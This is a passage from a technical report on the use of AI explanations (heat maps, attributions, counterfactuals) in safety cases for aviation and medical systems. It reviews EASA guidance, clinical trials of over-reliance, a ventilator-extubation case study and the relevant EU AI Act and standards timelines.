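EASA also recognises that a detailed explanation takes up the user's attention, while a terse one may confuse them. Users can therefore get some of the explanation in training, an approach EASA calls "latent explainability". A pilot who has learnt that snow on the markings interferes with the detector can work out in flight why it has stopped detecting the runway.

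According to EASA, influences on trust include explanations, the user's past experience with the system, its maturity and how predictable its decisions are. An explanation that warns of a malfunction will not, and should not, increase trust. Heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) valued explanations but said trust grows through consistent performance and experience of real cases. EASA adds that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail. Designers should be careful with that suggestion, because users who trust a system too much most need a reason to doubt it.

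### Route advice for air traffic controllers

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025), a small network steers one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone on a grid of 40 by 40 nautical miles. Its six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, heading and distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. For each of three actions (turn five degrees left, hold course, turn five degrees right), the network estimates the total future reward, Q, and it picks the action with the highest Q.

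The explanation is a bar chart of the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each input. The bars for the zone's coordinates were longest near the zone, and those for the target were longest near the end of the flight. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the target.

The chart does not explain why the network prefers one turn to another. If moving the zone a mile closer lowered all three values by 10, the zone's bar would be long but the advice would stay the same. The zone is also fixed in the paper's environment, so training gave the network no information about how its advice should change if the zone moved. A long bar is therefore no evidence that the network would avoid a zone somewhere else.

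Mehmeti and colleagues call the chart a preliminary approach and report no test with controllers. They plan to add counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the advice to be different. These would probably be more useful to a controller deciding whether to pass on an instruction to turn.

### Over-reliance and biased advice

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define over-reliance as relying on a model when it does worse than the person would alone, and under-reliance as ignoring it when it does better. Automation bias, a related term from aviation research, means accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Explanations are supposed to reduce over-reliance by exposing bad reasons for an output.

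*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

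One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An attentive clinician could in principle have recognised the fault.

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

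| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the models were biased, the heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were with no model. The participants worked from written cases and saw only three biased predictions each, so they had little chance to learn what a suspicious map looks like.

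Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

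### When heat maps helped people overrule a system

The best evidence that explanations help operators comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Factory workers at Siemens had 35 minutes to check 200 images of electronic products for defects. Every worker saw a quality score from the AI system and a picture of a faultless product, and a random half also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the system's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for the others, and were no slower, at about five seconds per image.

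The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps again raised average accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8% (measured so that images with and without lesions counted equally). This time the gain came from radiologists following more of the correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%), although they also overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%).

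If a system with the same effect on radiologists read 1,000 X-rays and was wrong on 100 of them, radiologists without heat maps would reject 248 correct predictions and accept 42 wrong ones. With heat maps, they would reject 161 correct predictions and accept 49 wrong ones. Total errors would fall from 290 to 210, but the radiologists would catch fewer of the system's mistakes. An assessor who relies on people to catch those mistakes needs to know how many wrong predictions they accept, which can't be determined from overall accuracy alone. In the experiment, radiologists with and without heat maps found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the heat maps did not make them miss more disease overall.

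Workers can probably check a highlighted region more easily than radiologists can. A worker can compare it with the picture of the faultless product and see that a component is missing. A radiologist looking at a highlighted part of a lung still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

### Recent trials and pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. People who had AI support with explanations outperformed those with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed those who had AI support without explanations by only 0.09. This means a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform one with only the predictions about 52.5% of the time. The advantage from adding explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low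 risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk, so weak study design may account for part of the apparent benefit.

Feedback may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. With explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty interval included zero. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

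The result is nevertheless plausible, because people can learn which explanations accompany wrong outputs only if they find out which outputs were wrong. A radiologist may wait months to learn that a shadow was cancer. In a flight simulator, pilots can find out immediately whether an output was wrong, so an airline could test whether training with this feedback makes them better at rejecting wrong outputs.

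Written explanations from language models have produced larger gains, but it is unclear whether they did so by helping people reject errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice and by 7.2 over a plain diagnosis. However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%). The reasoning was still associated with higher accuracy in a regression that adjusted for this, but it had no significant effect in a comparison restricted to cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format.

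When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw the plain output. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, they adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, although doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early.

Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when the model also explained its estimate by showing similar images from its training data. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant, but the average hid opposite effects. Some participants did better with explanations and others did worse, and nothing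 the researchers knew beforehand, including participants' experience, predicted who would benefit. The explanations increased participants' confidence without significantly changing how appropriately they relied on the model.

Other medical studies also have mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and SmoothGrad maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Some positive results come from studies in which the AI's advice was never wrong, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat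 screening* (2024), so they do not show whether explanations help clinicians reject incorrect advice.

Explanations should also be compared with simpler aids, such as a probability for each possible answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best form of support depended strongly on the task, and that written explanations worked best for logical reasoning. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that an explanation format that worked in one cockpit or clinic will work in another.

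### Validation or an explanation for each patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a clinician uses them for an individual patient. They instead recommend rigorous validation on data from the developer's own sources and from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve these aims. Babic and colleagues raised a related objection the same year, warning that explanations added after the fact produce "ersatz understanding" because the opaque model still makes the decision (reported in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*).

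One reply is that every explanation simplifies. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes a comparison with the ideal gas law, which explains real gases even though it leaves out much of their behaviour. But physicists know when the gas law fails, whereas a clinician looking at a heat map seldom knows whether it is faithful for that patient.

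*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) argues that explanations help to settle disagreements between a clinician and a system, because the clinician can check whether the factors behind the output make medical sense. According to the paper, this should work mostly for systematic errors, such as bias, and much less for random ones. Jabbour's biased models made such systematic errors, but the heat maps gave no significant protection. The argument is stronger where users can verify what the explanation points to, as the factory workers could.

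Others think the requirement should depend on the circumstances. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a review of the arguments, reports the view that the need for explanations grows with the consequences of a decision and the degree of automation. It also reports that some authors would accept an unexplained system where patients have no good alternative, for example in regions with few specialists.

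The trials support Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts about heat maps for individual patients, but validating the model is not enough on its own. Validation does not measure what clinicians do with the model's outputs, and it can miss a shortcut present in both the training data and the outside data, as with the COVID-19 X-rays. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) notes that a clinician's presence counts as oversight only if the clinician has the knowledge, attention, authority and opportunity to intervene.

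A manufacturer can measure this by having clinicians use the product with and without explanations on cases that include wrong outputs. If wrong outputs are as rare as in practice, the trial needs very many cases to measure how often clinicians reject them. Including more wrong outputs may make clinicians more suspicious than they would be at work, in which case the trial will overstate how many errors they would catch.

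## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

A heat map in a safety case is evidence only if someone can state which claim it supports and why the claim follows. Few studies have worked this out in detail. Jia, McDermid and colleagues did so in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), for a network that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. They explained the network with several techniques and placed each result in a safety argument, so a reader can check every step.

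### A network that predicts when to remove a breathing tube

Patients who cannot breathe unaided have a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. If doctors remove the tube (extubation) too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. The network uses 25 inputs, such as heart rate, sedation level and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour. An output above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records.

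The safety requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely" includes no number, unlike the requirement for the pedestrian detector at the crossing, so no result could show that the network fails to meet it. An assessor would first ask how many hours early or late a prediction may be, and how often.

Jia and colleagues compared six types of model by AUROC, a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The convolutional network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. They chose the network for its performance and planned to use explanations to make up for its opacity.

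A safety case needs the model's error rates at the threshold that the hospital will use, including how often it would recommend removing a tube too soon. An AUROC of 0.923 does not provide these rates. A model with this AUROC could, for example, be right in 84% of the hours when a patient is ready and 84% of the hours when the patient is not. If patients were ready in 50 of 1,000 hours, the model would correctly report readiness in 42 hours and wrongly report it in 152, so almost four out of five "ready" outputs would be premature.

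### Influential training cases

Some patients in the records needed the tube again within 48 hours. Premature extubation may have been the cause, in which case a network trained on their records would learn to classify similar patients as ready for extubation. Jia and colleagues trained one network without these patients and one with them, and overall accuracy differed only slightly. They then randomly picked a test case on which the networks disagreed. The network trained without these patients correctly predicted continued ventilation, while the other predicted readiness.

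To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how a test prediction would change if one training case counted slightly more. For a training case z and a test case t, the score is

∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score means that the training case helps the test prediction, and a negative score means that it harms it. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were failed extubations. Among the failed extubations with a large influence, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore left these patients out of the training data.

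The decision may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. If failed extubations made up 10% of the training cases, three or more would appear among 15 randomly chosen cases about 18% of the time. The analysis also covers only one test case, where leaving these patients out happened to give the right answer. The team already had both networks, so it could have answered the question without influence scores by counting how often each was right when they disagreed.

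Excluding these patients could also hide the hazard, because they are the ones premature extubation may have harmed. The test data must still include them, with labels that do not treat the failed extubation as correct. Influence scores are more useful for choosing which records a doctor should check for errors, a use Jia and colleagues also recommend.

### A ranking that agrees with clinicians

Jia and colleagues next used DeepLIFT to score the inputs, averaging the scores over the whole dataset. The five highest-ranked inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking matched the clinicians' expectations and overlapped with a published weaning checklist, which the researchers took as evidence that the network had learnt valid clinical associations.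 They preferred a ranking to extracted rules because clinicians can agree on the important factors more easily than on rules.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence if a faulty network would often produce it too. Suppose that one candidate network in five has a dangerous fault, and that the expected inputs rank highest for 90% of sound networks and 60% of faulty ones. The expected ranking then lowers the probability of a fault only from 20% to 14%. The ranking also doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the network's output. Oxygen could rank second for a network that treated a high oxygen setting as a sign of readiness, just as it would for a sound network.

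Clinicians choose the ventilator mode, sedation and pressure settings, and they change them when preparing to remove the tube. The network may therefore have learnt to recognise that staff have begun weaning, rather than that the patient is ready. Such a network would do well on past records and match the checklist, because the staff were following similar rules, but it would be of little use for deciding when to begin weaning. A developer could test for this by measuring accuracy only in the hours before the staff changed any settings.

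The scores close to zero need a separate check. DeepLIFT's reference was an imaginary patient with every input set to its lowest value in the data. Any input already at its lowest value therefore gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it. If the software coded the largest ethnic group as 0, ethnicity would score zero for everyone in that group. Averaging can also hide an effect, since attributions of +0.2 for men and −0.2 for women average to zero in a balanced dataset. To test direct dependence, the developer can change the recorded ethnicity or gender of every patient, rerun the network and count the changed outputs.

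### Five changes for one patient

Jia and colleagues used the program DiCE to generate three counterfactual explanations for a 78-year-old woman for whom the network's output was 0.93, well above the threshold for continued ventilation. The examples changed five, nine and five inputs, and lowered the output to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. The researchers concluded that at least five inputs have to change to reverse the prediction, and that the network is robust for this patient. They added that one patient is not enough to show that it is robust in general.

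The conclusion is too strong even for this patient. DiCE searches for examples, so finding one with five changes proves that five are enough, but not that four are too few. Several of the changes look incidental. In one example, blood oxygen saturation falls from 98% to 96% and the volume of each breath rises from 541 to 560 millilitres. Only three changes appear in all three examples: a lower pressure setting, a different ventilator mode and a successful spontaneous breathing trial, in which the patient breathes with little or no help. These three may be enough, and the developer could find out just by running the network on the 30 smaller combinations of the five changes in each example.

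A fuller test is practical because the model has so few inputs. With 20 values for each of the 25 inputs, changing one input at a time takes 500 runs per patient, and changing every pair takes 120,000. If none of these changes reversed the output for any patient in a random sample of 299, the developer could be 95% confident that none would do so for at least 99% of similar patients.

In both five-change counterfactuals, the network classifies the patient as ready to have her tube removed despite two contrary signs. She is still receiving 100% oxygen, although clinicians normally reduce the oxygen well before they remove the tube. Her spontaneous breathing rate is still zero, although she has supposedly passed a spontaneous breathing trial. These may be impossible combinations that DiCE should have ruled out. They may also show that a recorded success in the breathing trial can outweigh contrary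 signs, in which case a mistaken entry in the record could lead to a dangerous recommendation. A developer should investigate these combinations before using the examples as evidence of safety.

### The place of each result in the argument

Jia and colleagues draw their argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of laying out a safety case as a tree. Rectangles contain claims, called goals, and parallelograms contain strategies for splitting a claim into smaller ones. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence, other boxes give context, and diamonds mark claims that still need work.

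The top claim is that the model meets the timely-extubation requirement. The strategy divides this claim by development stage: data, choice of algorithm, learning, and verification and validation.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Work the researchers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of six models | The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | None |
| Influential training cases | The trained model respects the safety requirement | Other training decisions, such as parameter settings |
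| DeepLIFT ranking | The model has learnt valid clinical associations | None |
| Counterfactuals for one patient | The model is robust | More patients |

The claims about data quality and correct software have no supporting evidence because the study did not cover those subjects in detail. Jia and colleagues see no role for explanations in showing that the software is correct, and leave that to established methods such as code analysis.

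Drawing the argument makes its gaps easy to see, but only those that its creators recognised. The branch on clinical associations looks complete but has no claim that DeepLIFT's scores are faithful to this network. Its claims are that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice, given the method's general advantages, and that clinical evidence supports the ranking. If the scores are not faithful, the clinicians approved a ranking that does not describe the model, and the diagram would not show this.

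Jia and colleagues do not consider their evidence sufficient for using the network with patients. They expect that clinical trials will often be necessary, and conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. One reason is that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanation methods. Another is that an explanation describes what a model does, while someone with clinical knowledge has to judge whether the model ought to do it. Jia and colleagues also advise regenerating the explanations after every update, since the old ones describe a model no longer in use.

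### A reusable argument pattern

The missing claim about faithfulness appears in an earlier pattern from the same university. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a GSN template with blanks for the developer to fill in. Its top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in a given context. Three claims support it:

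- The method is right. It gives the type of explanation that the project needs, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right. The explanation reaches the people who need it, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right. Those people can understand it.

The developer must first state why the project needs explanations. A developer looking for weaknesses in a trained model and an investigator studying one accident need different explanations, so a single heat-map tool may satisfy Ward and Habli's pattern for one but not the other. Ward and Habli also propose revising the argument at each stage, from data collection to use.

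Ward and Habli demonstrate the pattern on a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and a second network uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own procedure. Ward and Habli argue that this explanation is faithful by definition, because the map is part of the system rather than a later approximation of it.

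The second network receives only the tissue map, so nothing absent from the map can affect the diagnosis, which is an advantage over a heat map. But both networks remain opaque, as Ward and Habli acknowledge. The first may draw a plausible boundary in the wrong place, and the second may respond to a detail of the map that no clinician would consider relevant. The evidence is also weak for the other two claims, that clinicians need the map and that they will understand it, because the argument includes no test of whether they catch more errors with it. Experiments with heat maps have shown that such an improvement can't be assumed.

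Ward and Habli warn that even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead. It may not capture causes, several different explanations may match equally well, and a small change to the input may alter the explanation a great deal. A developer who uses the pattern therefore needs a separate test for each, since a high score for matching the outputs rules out none of these problems. The pattern also ends at the claim that the model is interpretable, so the safety case still has to link that claim to a hazard, for example by showing that engineers used the explanations to find and remove a shortcut.

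### Wording a claim that the evidence can support

Explanations often end up supporting claims that are too broad. The ventilator results could support these narrower ones:

| Broad claim | Claim that the result supports | What would defeat the narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learnt valid clinical associations | Against a reference patient with every input at its minimum, DeepLIFT gives the highest average scores to five inputs that clinicians also use | An error in the calculation, or scores that cancel out in the average |
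| The model is robust | For one patient, DiCE found reversals that needed five or more changes, and none with fewer | A rerun of the search that finds a reversal with four changes |
| Leaving out failed extubations makes the model safer | For one test case, three of the 15 most harmful training cases were failed extubations | Retraining that shows these cases did no harm to the prediction |

The narrower claims are true but add little support to the safety case, which suggests that the developer needs a different experiment. To test a claim about what a network relies on, the developer can usually change the relevant part of the input and observe the output.

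Take the runway detector whose training images contain a simulator artefact. "The heat maps show that the detector looks at the runway" is too vague to test. A developer could claim instead:

1. In at least 99% of clear-weather approach images, the installed version stops reporting a runway when surrounding terrain replaces the whole runway.
2. In at least 99% of those images, it still reports the runway when other terrain replaces everything else.

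Both claims specify the version, the conditions, the change and the pass mark. If all 299 independently sampled images pass a test, the developer can be 95% confident of the 99% figure. Both claims are necessary. A detector that responds to either the runway or the artefact fails the first test, because the artefact still triggers a detection. A detector that needs both the runway and the artefact passes the first test but fails the second. Only a detector that relies on the runway alone passes both tests.

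Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and a good safety case lists the defeaters its developer looked for. Some contradict the claim directly, such as a batch of images in which the detection survives without the runway. Others leave the results intact but make them irrelevant or unreliable. These could affect the first claim:

| Possible defeater | Check |
|---|---|
| Any edit of that size stops the detection | Replace an equally large area beside the runway, which should leave the detection in place |
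| The replacement terrain still looks like a runway | Have people who do not know the purpose of the test look for runways in the edited images |
| The artefact lies inside the runway's outline, so the edit removes it too | Repeat the test on photographs from real approaches |
| The sample has too few narrow or worn runways | Compare the sample with the operational design domain and report results for each type |
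| Conversion for the onboard computer changed the network | Repeat the test on the converted version |

A heat map can suggest further claims to test by editing the input, and the safety case then relies on the results of those tests. But a developer who skips a test because a heat map shows no obvious problem is relying on the map itself.

EASA applies a similar distinction to AI-based tools that approved aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which means formally showing that it is fit for its job. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. Some explanation tools are themselves learnt models, including sparse autoencoders and generators that fill in masked regions, so a developer who relies on their output without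 checking it could have to qualify them.

### What EASA asks of developers

EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, sets three objectives for explanations meant for developers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The applicant should list everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise (EXP-01), and state what each of them needs (EXP-02). The applicant should also identify and document the methods that meet those needs, for the network as a whole, for single outputs or for both (EXP-03).

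Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect bias that remains in the trained or installed model, and help show that unintended behaviours are absent. Masking and editing can show that an output depends on a particular input, and several techniques can suggest a bias that an engineer can then confirm. The absence of unintended behaviours is much harder to support, because the available techniques have missed many planted faults. An applicant who wants to use explanations for this purpose should name the behaviours in question and report how often the method finds each one when it is present.

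For EXP-03, EASA refers to the methods in *CoDANN II*. Some explain the whole network, using pictures of filters, generated images and the inputs that most activate a unit. Others explain single outputs, using local approximations such as LIME, displays of activations, and heat maps. EASA calls this material illustrative, since it mainly concerns convolutional networks for vision and will change as research and standards develop. Using a method from the list therefore does not guarantee approval. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* similarly notes that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the operational design domain, but that no regulatory guidance specifies the tools for meeting them.

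For the runway detector, an applicant might begin like this:

| Who needs an explanation | Need | Method and result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Development engineer | To find cues other than the runway | Heat maps for leads, then edits that remove each suspected cue |
| Certification authority | To check that the detector depends on the runway | Results of the two replacement tests, with the sampling plan |
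| Accident investigator | To learn why the detector missed a particular runway | The recorded frame, run again on the installed version with parts of it masked |

EASA treats learning assurance, the controlled process of specifying requirements, managing data, and training and verifying a network, as a prerequisite for explainability. This process must first establish confidence in the network's performance, and the paper calls explainability "impractical" without that confidence. The order makes sense because a faithful explanation of an unreliable detector does not make it reliable. EASA also concedes that learning assurance may not reveal enough about how a complex network works internally, and expects explanations to support the learning-assurance objectives.

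Six further objectives concern the system in service and are easier to verify. The system must indicate its confidence in each output (EXP-04). It must also monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, its outputs are within the specified performance limits and its confidence is high enough (EXP-05 to EXP-07). The monitoring results must be recorded (EXP-08), along with the data that investigators need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). Investigators can apply a better explanation method years later only if the input frames have been kept. For airborne systems, EASA expects the data to be stored in a memory that survives a crash.

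### Where the aviation rules stand

Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA states that it is neither definitive nor detailed. The agency can still refer to it in a certification project before formal rules exist. The first step towards those rules was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or work with people. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the notice's requirements as independent of any technology, so the final rules are unlikely to prescribe one explanation method.

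Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date. The consolidation phase of EASA's programme runs until 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

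EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA still listed the document as "proposed" on its download page in early December 2026. A developer starting now can use the objectives in Issue 02 but should expect the details to change.

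### Other standards and the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, most of the guidance is also about arguments and processes and leaves the choice of explanation method to the developer.

| Document | Scope and status | Where an explanation fits |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS (2021) | Voluntary process for learnt components in autonomous systems | As evidence for claims about the data, the training or the model |
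| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | International specification for AI in road vehicles | As support for the assurance argument on an AI system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Technical report on AI and functional safety, without requirements | As one way to deal with a model's lack of transparency |
| Article 13 of the EU AI Act | Binding law for high-risk systems, not yet in application | As information that helps users interpret an output |

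Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS, a process that supplies GSN patterns and lists the evidence for each stage. Jia and colleagues consider it good high-level guidance but find that it does not explain in enough detail how to meet its objectives, and they offer their case study as a complement.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards can cover Class I. They cannot fully cover Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A neural network in a safety function could belong in Class II only if its developer can show that the additional methods, including any explanation techniques, work. ISO and IEC planned to follow this report with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would add requirements.

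Article 13, by contrast, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include information on accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. The article does not require a heat map for every output or set a standard for how faithfully an explanation must reflect the model. A hospital could therefore receive clear instructions for the ventilator model even if no one had established whether the model responds to the patient's condition or to the staff's preparations.

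An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would apply to the ventilator model if a company sold it in the EU as a high-risk medical device. The Commission may limit the Act's application where a sector's own law has equivalent requirements for AI.

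White & Case also list aviation equipment under the 2028 date, but the Act applies to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which connects the requirements for high-risk systems to aviation law. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements. The articles that make such connections have applied since 27 July 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The maker of a runway detector should therefore look to EASA's rules for the practical form of Article 13. Machinery is now treated similarly. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028.

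Developers also lack the technical standards that would make compliance easier to show. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the quality management standard came out in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development that month.

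### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that for safety-critical tasks, developers should use models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or sums with a few terms, instead of relying on explanations of opaque models. Jia and colleagues report her argument that an explanation added afterwards "must be wrong", because one that matched the model completely could replace it.

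For a safety case, the main advantage of an interpretable model is that an assessor can check negative claims. In the logistic regression for the ventilator task, a weight of zero for ethnicity would prove that recorded ethnicity has no direct effect on any prediction, whereas a DeepLIFT score close to zero would not prove this for the network. Neither result would rule out an indirect effect through other inputs that vary with ethnicity.

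Jia and colleagues agree that an interpretable model is preferable if it performs about as well. They chose the network because its AUROC was 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression. That difference could matter a great deal to patients. Under the assumptions used earlier for the network, the logistic regression would be right about 75% of the time and would wrongly indicate readiness in about 240 of 1,000 hours, compared with 152 for the network.

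The comparison is inconclusive, however. Its only interpretable models were logistic regression and a single decision tree. Jia and colleagues mention generalised additive models, which add up one curve per input and can capture effects that logistic regression misses, but did not test one. The random forest also scored lower than the single decision tree (0.748 against 0.808), although combining many trees usually improves on one, so some of the models may have been poorly tuned. A developer who rejects interpretable models for their performance should show evidence of a serious attempt to build a good one.

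Images are a harder case for Rudin's position. Unlike the inputs to the ventilator model, a pixel has no meaning by itself, so nobody could interpret a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, despite its simple form. Jia and colleagues note that even supposedly interpretable models become hard to follow when they have too many inputs. Designers can still make part of an image system understandable. The retinal system produces a tissue map, and the runway-corner network has a final stage so small that the information about the runway has to be in the layer before it. Both designs still contain large networks that nobody can read, but they reduce the number of places where an assessor has to rely on an explanation.

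The claim that an explanation must be wrong holds for a simple model that is supposed to imitate a complex one everywhere, but a statement about one aspect of a network can be completely true without replacing the network. For example, a verifier might prove that the runway detector reports a runway whenever the artefact is clearly visible, whatever the runway looks like. That result would be exact, and enough to reject the detector. Replacement tests also give true results about the images tested, even though they describe very little of the computation.

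Rudin's objection is strongest against the common practice of picking an opaque model for a small gain in accuracy and adding heat maps to reassure the assessor. Jia and colleagues ask developers to record in the safety case why they chose their model. That record should include the best interpretable model they could build, its error rates at the intended threshold, and the claims an assessor could have checked directly if the developers had chosen it.
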